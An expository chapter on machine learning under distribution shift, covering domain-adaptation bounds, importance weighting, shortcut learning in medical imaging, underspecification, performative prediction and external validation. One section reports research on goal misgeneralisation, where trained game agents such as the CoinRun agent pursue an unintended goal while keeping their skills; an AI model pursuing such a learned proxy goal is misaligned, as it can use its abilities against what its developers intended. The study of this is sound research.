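### Adding the distance between the environments

All these guarantees are about $P$. To get from $P$ to $Q$, we need some measure of how far apart they are. The **total variation distance** is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two environments give to the same event:

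$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)=\sup_A |P(A)-Q(A)|$$

One such event is that the model makes a mistake. Its probability is $R_P(f)$ in training and $R_Q(f)$ in deployment, so the two cannot differ by more than the distance:

$$R_Q(f)\le R_P(f)+\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)$$

If the model has a 2% error in $P$ and the distance is 0.3, its error in $Q$ can be up to 32%. It reaches 32% if the shift replaces 30% of the cases, all of which the model got right, with cases it gets wrong.

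The bound can be very pessimistic. The pedestrian detector described earlier had an error of 2.9% when 5% of images were taken at night, and 11% when half were. If day and night images do not otherwise change, the distance between these environments is 0.45, and the bound is 47.9%. If a new hospital's scanner prints a small logo on every image, the distance is 1, because the logo is always present in one environment and never in the other. The bound then does not rule out any error rate, even for a model that ignores the logo.

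The distance is also hard to measure. *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010) notes that no finite sample gives an accurate estimate of it for arbitrary distributions. The paper states a version of the bound that separates the change in inputs from the change in the correct answers. Its distance is twice the usual one, which makes its bound looser than necessary. *Lecture 2* (Tian, 2024) uses the usual distance.

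### A bound based on disagreements

Ben-David and colleagues then replace total variation with a distance that ignores differences irrelevant to the model. The model comes from some family of rules $\mathcal H$, such as all straight boundaries. For any two rules in the family, we can compare how often they disagree in $P$ with how often they disagree in $Q$. Let $D$ be the largest difference over all pairs:

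$$D=\sup_{g,g'\in\mathcal H}\big|P[g(x)\ne g'(x)]-Q[g(x)\ne g'(x)]\big|$$

Researchers call $2D$ the $\mathcal H\Delta\mathcal H$-divergence. Suppose each rule in the family flags patients above some age. Rules with cut-offs of 60 and 70 disagree only about patients between those ages, so $D$ is the largest difference between training and deployment in the share of patients in any one age range. If 10% of training patients and 35% of deployment patients are between 70 and 90, and no other range differs by more, then $D$ is 0.25. Differences in blood pressure do not affect $D$, because no rule uses blood pressure.

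The bound also needs a measure of whether any single rule could work in both environments. Let $g^*$ be the rule in the family with the smallest sum of errors in the two, and call this sum $\lambda$:

$$\lambda=R_P(g^*)+R_Q(g^*)$$

For two possible answers, the proof takes three steps. When $f$ is wrong on a deployment case, either $g^*$ is wrong too or the two rules disagree. Therefore

$$R_Q(f)\le R_Q(g^*)+Q[f\ne g^*]$$

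By the definition of $D$, the rules cannot disagree much more often in deployment than in training:

$$Q[f\ne g^*]\le P[f\ne g^*]+D$$

And whenever they disagree on a training case, one of them must be wrong:

$$P[f\ne g^*]\le R_P(f)+R_P(g^*)$$

Putting these together gives

$$R_Q(f)\le R_P(f)+D+\lambda$$

With a training error of 2%, $D=0.10$ and $\lambda=0.03$, the error in deployment is at most 15%. The proof requires only that $g^*$ exists, so nobody has to find it.

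### Which terms can be measured

A held-out test measures $R_P(f)$. Estimating $D$ requires inputs from both environments but no correct answers, so a hospital could use the records of current patients whose outcomes are still unknown. The usual method is to train a second classifier to tell which environment an input came from. If the best possible classifier is right with probability $a$ on an even mix of inputs from the two environments, the estimate of $D$ is $2a-1$, which is 0 if the classifier can only guess and 1 if it is always right.

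This classifier gives $D$ exactly only if it is the best of all those that mark where two rules in $\mathcal H$ disagree. Finding the best one is computationally intractable for most families, so practitioners use a good one instead. This makes the estimate of $D$ too low, so the resulting bound can be lower than the true error. To account for sampling error, the published theorem adds about 21 percentage points to the bound at 95% confidence, for straight boundaries in ten variables and 100,000 inputs from each environment.

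Measuring $\lambda$ requires correct answers from deployment. A developer who had enough of these could measure $R_Q(f)$ directly and would not need the bound. Most of the bounds in *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory* (Redko, Morvant and colleagues, 2020) share this problem because they contain a term that cannot be estimated.

*On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) uses a simple example to show that assuming $\lambda$ is small can be a serious mistake. Training inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0, and the correct answer is "yes" above −0.5. Deployment inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2, and the correct answer is "yes" below 1.5. A rule that says "yes" between −0.5 and 1.5 is perfect in both places. Now suppose the developer, to make the environments look alike, adds 1 to every training input and subtracts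 1 from every deployment input.

Both sets of inputs are then spread evenly between 0 and 1, so $D$ is zero. The correct answer is now "yes" for inputs above 0.5 in training and for inputs below 0.5 in deployment. A model with no errors in training therefore gets every deployment case wrong. The bound still holds because $\lambda$ has risen from 0 to 1, but this rise can't be detected from the inputs alone.

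According to *Transferability in Deep Learning* (2022), the bound is loose because $D$ takes the worst case over every pair of rules. The proof only uses pairs that include $f$, and a later version tightens the bound by fixing one of the two rules to be the model under evaluation.

### Inputs absent from training

No bound can remove the difficulty of inputs that never occur in training. Let $A$ be a set of inputs with probability zero under $P$ and probability $q$ under $Q$, such as night images for a detector trained only on daytime images. The following proof is in Zhao.

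Imagine two worlds with the same inputs and the same correct answers outside $A$. Inside $A$, every correct answer is "yes" in one world and "no" in the other. Training data never include an input from $A$, so they look the same in both worlds, and a learner that sees only such data must produce the same model $f$. On each input in $A$, this model is right in one world and wrong in the other. Its error rates from $A$ in the two worlds therefore add up to $q$, and in at least one of them

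$$R_Q(f)\ge \frac{q}{2}$$

If 20% of deployment cases are of this kind, some world consistent with the training data gives an error of at least 10%. With ten possible answers instead of two, the same argument gives at least 18%, because a fixed guess matches only one of the ten answers. Once the model is finished, there is also a possible world in which it is wrong on all of these cases, so its error is at least 20%.

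Neither more training data nor a better algorithm can guarantee low error in deployment when two possible worlds produce the same training data but have different correct labels in deployment. Unlabelled deployment inputs don't help either, since they are the same in both worlds. Even assuming covariate shift, where the distribution of labels given an input stays the same, is not enough, because it doesn't constrain the labels of inputs that never occur in training.

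*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Lu and colleagues, 2010) proves that a learner with both labelled training data and unlabelled deployment inputs can still fail under covariate shift if only one of $D$ and $\lambda$ is small. Much stronger assumptions can make learning possible but still impractical. In some of the settings studied in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David and Urner, 2012), the number of cases a learner needs grows without limit as the number of possible inputs grows, although most of those cases can be unlabelled, which makes them cheaper to collect.

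A daytime pedestrian detector can still work well at night without contradicting the impossibility result. An engineer may have good reasons to expect this, since pedestrians have much the same shape after dark. But those reasons come from knowledge of pedestrians and cameras, and the engineer cannot infer them from the detector's daytime error rate.

### Importance weighting and its price

If every kind of deployment case does occur in training, only at a different frequency, the developer can correct for this. Under covariate shift,

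$$R_Q(f)=\mathbb E_P\big[w(x)\,\ell(f(x),y)\big],\qquad w(x)=\frac{Q(x)}{P(x)}$$

where $Q(x)$ and $P(x)$ are the probabilities (or densities) of the input. This is **importance weighting**: a case counts for more if it is more common in deployment than in the test data. Developers can also use such weights when fitting a model.

For the pedestrian detector in the delivery fleet, each night image gets a weight of 0.50/0.05 = 10, and each day image gets 0.50/0.95 ≈ 0.53. The weighted error rate is then the correct 11%.

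The price is a larger margin of error, because half of the answer now depends on 5% of the images. Ben-David and colleagues prove a version of Hoeffding's inequality for weighted groups. If group $j$ has share $\beta_j$ in the data and share $\alpha_j$ in deployment, $n$ cases are worth only

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{\sum_j \alpha_j^2/\beta_j}$$

For the detector, 10,000 images are equivalent to 10,000 / (0.25/0.05 + 0.25/0.95) = 1,900, and the margin at 95% confidence grows from 1.4 to 3.1 points. The table shows results for other shares of night images when half of deployment is at night.

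| Night images among 10,000 | Effective number of cases | Margin (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 10,000 | 1.4 |
| 2,000 | 6,400 | 1.7 |
| 500 | 1,900 | 3.1 |
| 100 | 396 | 6.8 |
| 10 | 40 | 21 |
| 0 | none | no guarantee |

With no night images, the weight would require dividing by zero, and the impossibility result applies.

These figures assume that the developer knows the weights. This is realistic for day and night, but for whole images or medical records the developer must estimate the ratio of probabilities, which adds an error that the table leaves out. Weighting also assumes that the cases within each group stay similar. If the fleet drives on unlit country roads and the test images came from city streets, the error on its night images may not be 20%. Weighting also can't correct for a group that is missing from the data, such as the healthy older men in the blood-test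 example.

### Learners that may refuse

A learner that can refuse to supply a model when the deployment inputs look too different from the training inputs can offer guarantees that would otherwise be impossible. In *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023) give the learner labelled training data and a sample of unlabelled deployment inputs, and assume nothing about the distribution of the deployment inputs. With high probability, any model the learner supplies must have low error in deployment, and the learner must not refuse when the deployment and training inputs have the same distribution. In the basic version of this setting, the same rule gives the correct answers in both environments.

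One method compares averages, variances, correlations and more complicated averages of the inputs in the two environments. If any differ too much, the learner makes no predictions. Otherwise it fits a polynomial to the training data and predicts with the polynomial's sign. Another method, for straight boundaries through the centre of the data, uses the training cases to locate the boundary to within a narrow band. All boundaries that are still plausible give the same predictions outside this band, so the learner only has to check that few deployment inputs fall inside it.

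When boundaries are straight and training inputs are normally distributed, a combination of these methods runs in reasonable time, even with many input variables. Earlier approaches based on $D$ had no efficient algorithm for this. When no rule is perfect in both environments, the guaranteed upper limit on error grows in proportion to $\lambda$, and Klivans and colleagues prove that no learner of this type can avoid such a dependence. A learner still cannot tell from the unlabelled inputs whether the correct answers have changed.

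Certifying a model can also be much harder than learning it. A rule is monotone if changing an input from "no" to "yes" never changes the answer from "yes" to "no". For monotone rules with $d$ yes-or-no inputs, known learning algorithms take roughly $2^{\sqrt d}$ steps, while any learner that meets the two conditions needs roughly $2^{d}$. With 100 inputs, ignoring constants and smaller factors, that is about a thousand steps compared with $10^{30}$.

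A learner can meet the original conditions and still reject a tiny, harmless change in the inputs. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2024) also requires the learner to accept moderate changes. This is closer to what a hospital would need, since no two hospitals have the same patients. But the algorithms are for simple families of rules and convenient distributions, so a hospital could not yet use them to certify a large neural network.

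In a related approach called PQ learning, the learner refuses individual cases instead of the whole deployment sample. It tries to make few errors on the deployment cases it accepts while refusing few cases of the kind seen in training. For example, a detector trained on daytime images could accept images taken by day and refuse those taken at night. There is no general limit on how many deployment cases the learner may refuse, because sometimes it should refuse most of them. According to *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning* (2023), the guarantee requires the correct answers to follow the same rule in both environments, and uneven refusals can do harm. If a medical model mostly refuses patients from one ethnic group because the training data contained few of them, its low error on accepted cases doesn't help that group. In such a situation, the work recommends collecting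 more diverse data or not using machine learning at all.

### Calm periods and crises

Sometimes people know what kind of shift to expect but not when it will come. Poudel (2026), in *Regime-Arrival Uncertainty in Generalization Bounds under Distribution Shift*, models an environment that switches between a calm state and a crisis, as financial markets do. Let $\pi$ be the share of crisis cases in the training data, $\pi'$ their share in deployment, and $R_0$ and $R_1$ the model's error rates in calm and crisis. Then

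$$R_Q(f)-R_P(f)=(\pi'-\pi)(R_1-R_0)$$

If a model errs on 5% of calm cases and 35% of crisis cases, and the share of crisis cases rises from 2% in training to 20% in deployment, its error rises by 0.18 × 30 = 5.4 points. Its error stays the same if it does equally well in both states, or if crises are as common in the training data as in deployment. If the training data contain no crisis at all, Poudel proves that in some worlds every learner has extra error proportional to the chance of a crisis, however many calm cases it has. The proof again uses two worlds with identical training data.

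Long records can contain little evidence about rare changes, because consecutive days resemble each other. Suppose that each day a calm market has a 1% chance of entering a crisis, and a crisis has a 4% chance of ending. Poudel's formula then divides eight years of trading, about 2,000 days, into 10 nearly independent blocks.

Poudel tested the theory on ten stock indices from 2000 to 2025. Five types of model learned from eight years of data to predict whether an index would rise or fall the next day, and Poudel measured their errors over the following two years. The predicted penalty was the change in the share of crisis days multiplied by an estimate of $D$ between calm and crisis. Its rank correlation with the size of the gap was 0.729 (1 would be perfect agreement in ranking) when Poudel calculated it afterwards from the actual share of crisis days. When Poudel estimated that share from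 training data alone, the correlation was 0.084, which is indistinguishable from zero.

The 0.729 is weaker evidence than it looks, because Poudel calculated the gap from the same change in crisis share that appears in the penalty, so the two would tend to rise together in any data. The failed forecast is more informative. A classifier could tell calm days from crisis days almost perfectly, unsurprisingly, since Poudel had defined the two states by returns and volatility and gave the classifier similar measurements. But this did not make it possible to predict how much of the next two years would be spent in crisis.

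### Why the bounds predict observed results poorly

A practical objection is that we can learn little from these bounds about how real models behave. In *An Empirical Investigation of Domain Generalization with Empirical Risk Minimizers*, Vedantam, Lopez-Paz and Schwab (2021) trained about 12,000 neural networks on three collections of images, each divided into several environments. One collection contains handwritten digits rotated by different angles. They tested each network in an environment it had not seen and compared its error with the bound of Ben-David and colleagues and related versions of that bound.

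The bounds held but were loose. $\lambda$ was usually small, so one rule could have worked in both environments, but the distance between the environments was large. A model can do well despite a large distance. For example, two clouds of points may be far apart while the same straight line correctly separates the classes in both. The bounds were also poor at ranking the networks. For one version based on $D$, the rank correlation with the actual error was 0.50, and it fell to 0.14 without $\lambda$, which the researchers could calculate only because they had the correct answers. The correlation was much higher for ordinary error in the training environments (0.71) and for the average uncertainty of a network's predictions on the new images (0.73).

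A bound has to hold in the worst case consistent with the available facts, which may not be typical. The better predictors in this experiment, by contrast, work only while the correct answers stay roughly the same, as they generally did in these collections. In the example from Zhao and colleagues, the inputs looked identical in both environments but every answer was reversed, so the model's uncertainty would be the same in both and would not reveal that every prediction was wrong. The bound covers that case through $\lambda$.

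This defence is correct, but it doesn't help a hospital that has calculated a bound of 60% and must decide whether to switch on an alarm. A small number of labelled cases from $Q$ would help more. Hoeffding's inequality applies to $Q$ just as it does to $P$, so a hospital that establishes the correct answers for 1,000 randomly chosen patients of its own can measure the model's error on its patients to within 4.3 percentage points, with 95% confidence. It doesn't have to estimate $D$, guess $\lambda$ or know anything about the training data, but the result holds only while its patients and procedures stay the same.

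## Why a model with low error may rely on cues that fail elsewhere

A hospital that measures a model's error on its own patients learns how often the model fails, but not whether a new scanner will make it fail more often. The effect of a new scanner depends on which parts of the input the model uses. ERM chooses a rule by its average loss in $P$, so the rule will use any cue that predicts the outcome there, including **shortcuts** that fail in $Q$, such as the age differences in the blood-test data.

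*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) describes a hypothetical network that learns to tell cows from camels. Most photographs of cows show green pasture and most of camels show desert, so the network can do well by using the colour of the ground. It fails on a cow standing on a beach. D2L describes a similar problem at a company that trained a roadside detector for self-driving cars partly on images from a game engine. The engine drew every roadside with the same texture, and the detector learned to recognise that texture. It worked very well on test images from the same engine but failed badly in a real car.

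### An example with two cues

Suppose a model has to answer yes or no, both answers are equally common, and it has two cues. A stable cue is right in 80% of cases everywhere. A shortcut is right in 95% of cases in training and 10% in deployment. The cues are independent given the correct answer. For 1,000 cases in each environment:

| | Training | Deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Both cues right | 760 | 80 |
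| Only the shortcut right | 190 | 20 |
| Only the stable cue right | 40 | 720 |
| Both cues wrong | 10 | 180 |

The cues disagree in 230 training cases, and the shortcut is right in 190 of them. The classifier with the lowest training risk therefore follows the shortcut whenever they disagree, which is the same as using the shortcut alone. Its error is 5% in training and 90% in deployment. A classifier that used only the stable cue would have an error of 20% in both, but ERM does not select it because its training error is higher.

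A million training cases would lead to the same choice, and a held-out test would correctly measure an error of 5%. Importance weighting would not help either, because this is not covariate shift. When the cues disagree, the shortcut's chance of being right falls from 83% in training to 3% in deployment.

The model's confidence also gives little warning. If its probabilities are accurate in training, it is 99% confident when the cues agree and 83% confident when they disagree. Between training and deployment, its average confidence falls only from 95% to 87%, while its accuracy falls from 95% to 10%. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025), a paper on errors in language models, notes that many detectors of unusual inputs fail because a model that relies on a strong shortcut stays confident when it is wrong.

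Better stable evidence reduces the error a shortcut causes in deployment. With three independent stable cues, each right 80% of the time, the classifier with the lowest training error follows the shortcut unless all three stable cues contradict it. Its error is 3.2% in training and 44% in deployment. A majority vote of the three stable cues would have an error of 10.4% in both.

### Coloured digits

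Arjovsky and colleagues built an experiment with the same structure, Colored MNIST, from a standard collection of handwritten digits. They gave the digits 0 to 4 one label and 5 to 9 another, then flipped a random quarter of the labels, so that even a model that recognised every digit would predict the right label only 75% of the time. They also coloured every image red or green. The colour matched the label in 80% of one group of training images, 90% of another, and 10% of the test images.

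| | Accuracy in training | Accuracy in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Network fitted by ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| The same method on grey images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible using only shape | 75% | 75% |

Following colour alone would give about 85% in training and 10% in the test, so the first network was relying mainly on colour.

The training data contained a hint that colour was unreliable, because colour matched the label more often in one group than in the other. A method that uses this hint reached 66.9% accuracy in the test, but *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) reports failures on variants of the task. Developers usually shuffle data from different sources together before they split off a test set, as the makers of the original digit collection did with their writers. This makes the training and test data more alike, but it also hides which cues vary from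 one source to another.

In this experiment, colour was the better predictor during training. Networks can also rely on a shortcut when a stable cue would predict perfectly, because the shortcut is easier to learn. In *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) used images of two digits side by side. The left digit always gave the label, and a brighter digit on the right matched it in 97.5% of training images. Networks relied less on the brighter digit when trained with a higher learning rate, which makes each adjustment during training larger. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) finds that networks learn a shortcut more easily when it matches the label more often.

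### Recognising the hospital instead of the disease

A neural network can learn shortcuts that nobody deliberately put in its training data. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) studied 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital, 1.2% from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% from Indiana University. They trained a network on X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH, then tested it on new patients from all three systems.

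The network's AUROC was 0.931 on the pooled Mount Sinai and NIH patients and 0.815 in Indiana. But it was only 0.805 among the Mount Sinai patients and 0.733 among the NIH patients. The pooled figure can be higher than both because, in most of the pairs that AUROC compares, the positive case came from Mount Sinai and the negative one from NIH. Ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUROC of 0.861.

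A separate network correctly identified the hospital for more than 99.9% of the Mount Sinai and NIH X-rays. One clue was the metal token that technicians place beside the patient to mark left or right, but most regions of the image were enough by themselves to identify the hospital.

To test whether the pneumonia network was exploiting this, Zech and colleagues assembled five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In every set, 5% of patients had pneumonia, and only the split of those cases between the hospitals changed.

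| Prevalence at Mount Sinai | Prevalence at NIH | AUROC, same two hospitals | AUROC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted pneumonia, the better the network did in the ordinary test. That rise is clear, but it brought no benefit in Indiana. The drop in Indiana is less certain, because only 39 X-rays there showed pneumonia and each figure could be off by almost 0.1.

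Using data from a single hospital does not remove the problem. Mount Sinai's wards and emergency department used scanners from different manufacturers, and a network could distinguish their X-rays perfectly. Pneumonia was also more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%).

During the COVID-19 pandemic, several groups trained detectors on positive X-rays from one source and negative X-rays from another, which made the source a perfect predictor of the disease. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt such detectors and found that they lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from other hospitals. They also swapped the left-right markers between an X-ray of a patient with COVID-19 and an X-ray of a patient without it, which multiplied the model's odds of disease for the uninfected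 patient by about a million. Swapping random patches of the same size had much less effect. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* cites shortcuts as a major reason a review one year into the pandemic found few clinically usable models, and adds that more data does not necessarily help.

### Equal test scores and different behaviour

In the two-cue example, ERM selects the shortcut because it gives lower training error, so training the model again would produce the same fault. Suppose instead that both cues are right in 95% of training cases, and always in the same cases. Following either one gives an error of 5%, so the developer cannot tell from the training data which is better. If only the stable cue keeps working in deployment, the model's error there will be either 5% or 90%, depending on arbitrary details of training.

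D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure **underspecified** if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data. Their simplest example is a model of an epidemic. Early on, infections grow at a rate of $\beta-1/D$, where $\beta$ is the transmission rate and $D$ is the number of days a person stays infectious. A transmission rate of 0.3 with 10 infectious days and a rate of 0.7 with 2 infectious days both give growth of 0.2 per day, so they fit the early data equally well. But by the standard formula for this model, 30% of the population is infected at the peak in the first case and 4.5% in the second.

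D'Amour and colleagues found the same problem in large networks. They trained 50 copies of a standard image classifier, changing only the **random seed**, a number that determines the random choices made during training. Accuracy averaged 75.9% on ordinary test images, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 points, and 19.7% on heavily pixelated images, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on ordinary images was a poor predictor of its accuracy on the altered images.

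Ten separately trained copies of a model that detects eye disease in diabetics performed similarly on photographs from the types of camera used in training, but differed more on photographs from a new type. A clinic with that type of camera might get a better or a worse copy, and the standard test would not show which.

*Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) found a much larger effect in speech recognition. It compared six training runs that differed only in the order of the data and in which parts of the network were temporarily switched off during training. On clean recordings from the collection used in training, their word error rates were within 0.04 percentage points of each other. On Common Voice, a different collection, they were up to 8.57 points apart, and the run that did best on the original collection did worst. Harder recordings also produce more variation, but this explained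 only part of the difference. The variation was 1.1% of the average error on clean recordings, 4.7% on harder ones from the same collection, and 18.6% on Common Voice.

Underspecification also affects comparisons between products. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) uses simulations of medical imaging to show that variation between random seeds means more evidence is needed to call one model better than another. If a vendor tests only one trained copy of each model, the higher score may be due to the seed.

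Here, a model that uses the stable cue does as well in the ordinary test as one that uses the shortcut. In the original two-cue example, by contrast, a developer who avoids the shortcut has to accept a test error of 20% instead of 5%.

### Skilled agents with the wrong goal

In **reinforcement learning**, a program called an agent takes actions, and training adjusts it to collect more of a numerical reward. If something else always accompanies the reward in training, the agent may learn to seek that instead. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) uses the term **goal misgeneralisation** for cases in which an agent keeps its skills in a new environment but pursues the wrong goal.

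In one experiment, researchers trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent received a reward of 10 for the coin and nothing for anything else. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers then put it in random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles and ran to the end of the level, usually without collecting the coin.

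The agent still responded to coins to some extent, since it missed them less often than an agent that could not see them. An agent trained with the coin placed randomly in just 2% of levels pursued it much more reliably. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), a separate work that repeats the experiment, finds that spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of each training level is enough for the agent to find them anywhere. Both remedies are easy to apply, but only if the developer has thought to vary the coin's position.

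Other games gave similar results. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time, although training had not determined whether colour or shape mattered. Another agent was rewarded only for opening chests, which required keys. Keys were scarce in training. When they became plentiful, the agent often collected all of them before opening the remaining chests, even though the extra keys earned no reward.

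The claim that the CoinRun agent's goal was to move right is an interpretation of its behaviour. The agent might have been heading for the wall at the end, for example, though the researchers' further tests favoured moving right. Their formal definition depends only on behaviour. It requires that the agent earns little of the intended reward but acts more like an agent optimising some reward than like a program with no goal.

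Langosco and colleagues argue that this kind of failure can be more dangerous than a loss of skill, because an agent that has lost its skill may cause accidents, while a skilled agent can use its abilities to bring about very bad outcomes. Their experiments with game-playing agents show that skilled agents can fail this way, but not how common such failures are in other systems, such as language models trained largely on chat and then used as agents.

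### When the model changes the data

Applicants' shoes may predict repayment until a lender uses them to decide whom to approve, because applicants can then change their shoes. Suppose half of applicants would repay, and 80% of them wear Oxfords, compared with 20% of those who would default. Based on the historical data, a lender that approves everyone in Oxfords would expect 80% of its borrowers to repay. Once all applicants have learned the rule and bought Oxfords, the lender will approve everyone, and only 50% of its borrowers will repay.

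In **performative prediction**, the deployment environment depends on the model, so we can write it as $Q(f)$, and the risk that matters is $R_{Q(f)}(f)$. A held-out test measures the risk in an environment shaped by the lender's previous rules.

Refitting the model on new data may not help. When everyone wears Oxfords, shoes predict nothing, so the new model ignores them. Applicants go back to their usual shoes, which then predict repayment again, and the next model uses them. This cycle ends only if the lender arrives at a model that is the best choice for the environment it creates:

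$$R_{Q(f)}(f)\le R_{Q(f)}(g)\quad\text{for every available model }g$$

A different model might create an environment in which its own risk is even lower. A lender that lends only to people in Oxfords can see that more of them are defaulting, but it has no borrowers in sneakers to compare them with.

Spammers likewise rewrite their messages to get past a filter. A model that makes its own predictions come true, as in the radiotherapy example, is harder to detect because its measured error falls.

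### Signs before release

A simple check for shortcuts is to measure how well something irrelevant predicts the label by itself. In the pneumonia study, the hospital alone predicted the label with an AUROC of 0.861, which was a clear warning. So was the pooled score, which was higher than the score in either hospital. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, recall a similar finding that models tested on whether one sentence follows from another could often answer correctly after seeing only one of the two.

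*Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* uses models that each detect one cue, such as sharpness or contrast. If such a model can separate positive from negative X-rays, that cue is a possible shortcut. The paper found that sharpness and contrast were both possible shortcuts in one public COVID-19 collection, and that neither was in three others. However, a collection that passes these tests may still contain shortcuts that nobody tested for.

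A developer who suspects that a model relies on a particular cue can change only that cue, as DeGrave and colleagues did with the left-right markers. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) does this with robots that follow spoken or written instructions. If instruction A always came with visual cue A in training, and instruction B with cue B, the test swaps the cues. A robot that relies on the cue then carries out the wrong task. In *SpurAudio* (2026), a test of sound classifiers, accuracy fell when the background noise no longer matched the class, and fell further when the noise was associated with the wrong class.

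Developers can also compare average accuracy with accuracy in the worst-served group. In *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*, Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026) report that an ordinary ERM model averaged 80.0% on intensive-care records but only 72.1% in its worst group. Reliance on cues that fail elsewhere can cause a gap like this, but so can other problems, such as too little data on a group. Developers can find the gap only if they know which groups to compare, and some groups become important only later, as happened with new variants of COVID-19.

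Looking inside the model is less dependable. DeGrave and colleagues used maps of the image regions that influenced a prediction to form good hypotheses about which cues the model used, then checked them by altering the images. Lee and colleagues hope that such methods will one day expose faulty reasoning directly, but warn that current methods often give inconsistent results and that several explanations can fit the same behaviour.

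To detect underspecification, a developer has to train several copies of a model with different seeds and compare them on altered or unfamiliar inputs. Large differences on these inputs suggest underspecification if the copies score nearly the same on ordinary ones. Close agreement is only weak evidence against it, because the copies may all rely on the same shortcut.

To test an agent, the developer can list what always accompanied the reward in training, then build situations where the two occur separately. It also helps to score the agent on both the intended goal and the suspected wrong one. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) does this to rule out simple incompetence, since an agent that scores badly on the intended goal but well on the wrong one is still capable.

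Data collected before the model existed cannot include people's responses to its deployment. The lender can still ask who would gain from changing each input and how much the change would cost them. New shoes cost much less than most loans are worth. Paying off other debts costs more, and an applicant who does so may really be more likely to repay.

### When a shortcut is worth using

A cue that is right 95% of the time can be worth using even if it could fail one day. In the two-cue example, the shortcut is the better choice as long as it stays right more than 80% of the time. If it will either keep working as in training or drop to 10%, using it gives the lower expected error when the chance of the drop is below about 18%. A hospital might still refuse to use it, because that would mean accepting a small chance of being wrong about nine patients in ten.

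Many researchers recommend using only the causes of an outcome as inputs, because their effects should stay the same everywhere. *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection* (Zuo and Wang, 2026) reports that, in practice, models restricted this way often do no better than ERM, even in new environments. It suggests this is partly because developers rarely observe all the causes, and a cue that is not a cause can stand in for a missing one. For example, a laboratory result may reveal something about a patient's condition that nobody can measure directly.

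In their example, the outcome is $Y=C_1+C_2+\text{noise}$, but the developer can observe only $C_2$ and a stand-in $X=C_1-C_2+\text{noise}$. All the causes and noise terms are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. For models fitted before any shift, the expected squared errors are:

| Environment | Using $C_2$ only | Using $C_2$ and $X$ |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 2 | 1.5 |
| Average of the hidden cause $C_1$ rises by 4 | 18 | 5.5 |
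| Extra noise in $X$ with standard deviation 4 | 2 | 5.5 |

When the hidden cause shifts, the supposedly safe model, which leaves out $X$, does much worse than the model that uses $X$ as a stand-in for that cause, because $X$ carries information about the shift. Using $X$ does harm only when something disturbs $X$ itself.

The two kinds of shift look different even when the correct answers are unknown. Extra noise increases the variance of $X$ from 3 to 19, while a change in the average of $C_1$ does not affect it. Zuo and Wang use such differences to decide which cues to use in each new environment. Their method beat fixed choices of cues in simulations and two applications, though only slightly in the one that predicted income from census data. The method needs training environments in which the stand-in sometimes failed, and it cannot work if harmful and harmless shifts look the same in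 the inputs.

This is a good argument against discarding every cue that is not a cause. It doesn't justify using the hospital tokens, which indicate nothing about a patient's lungs beyond how common pneumonia was at two particular hospitals. A cue can also be reliable across hospitals and still be useless for diagnosis. Zech and colleagues mention the chest tubes that doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung. A model that detects the tube may find many collapsed lungs in X-ray collections from any hospital, but it will miss untreated patients in the emergency department.

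## Testing a model outside the environment it was trained in

The checks described so far find only the cues that a developer thinks to look for. **External validation**, measuring error on data from an environment not used in training, can also uncover failures that nobody predicted. It requires correct answers from the new environment, which usually take time and money to collect, so it matters where and how the developer tests.

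### Planning the test

Planning starts with a list of what will differ between the training environment and the places where people will use the model. For a hospital alarm, the list would include the patients, the equipment, the definition of the illness and staff habits, since a ward that orders more blood tests gives the model more data. It would also include mundane differences in record-keeping. In *Multi-environment evaluation and decision-level analysis of clinical prediction models under dataset shift*, Robalino-Díaz, Cabrera-Andrade and colleagues (2026) moved models that predict death in intensive care between two American collections of patient records. They had to keep urine measurements of creatinine separate from blood measurements, and they dropped body temperature because one collection lacked it for 91.8% of stays.

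The next step is to choose sites and dates so that these differences vary separately. If the only new hospital has both a different scanner and sicker patients, testers can't tell which one caused a rise in error. Later data from the original hospital would show the effect of time, and data from a second hospital with the original type of scanner would help separate the effect of the patients from that of the equipment.

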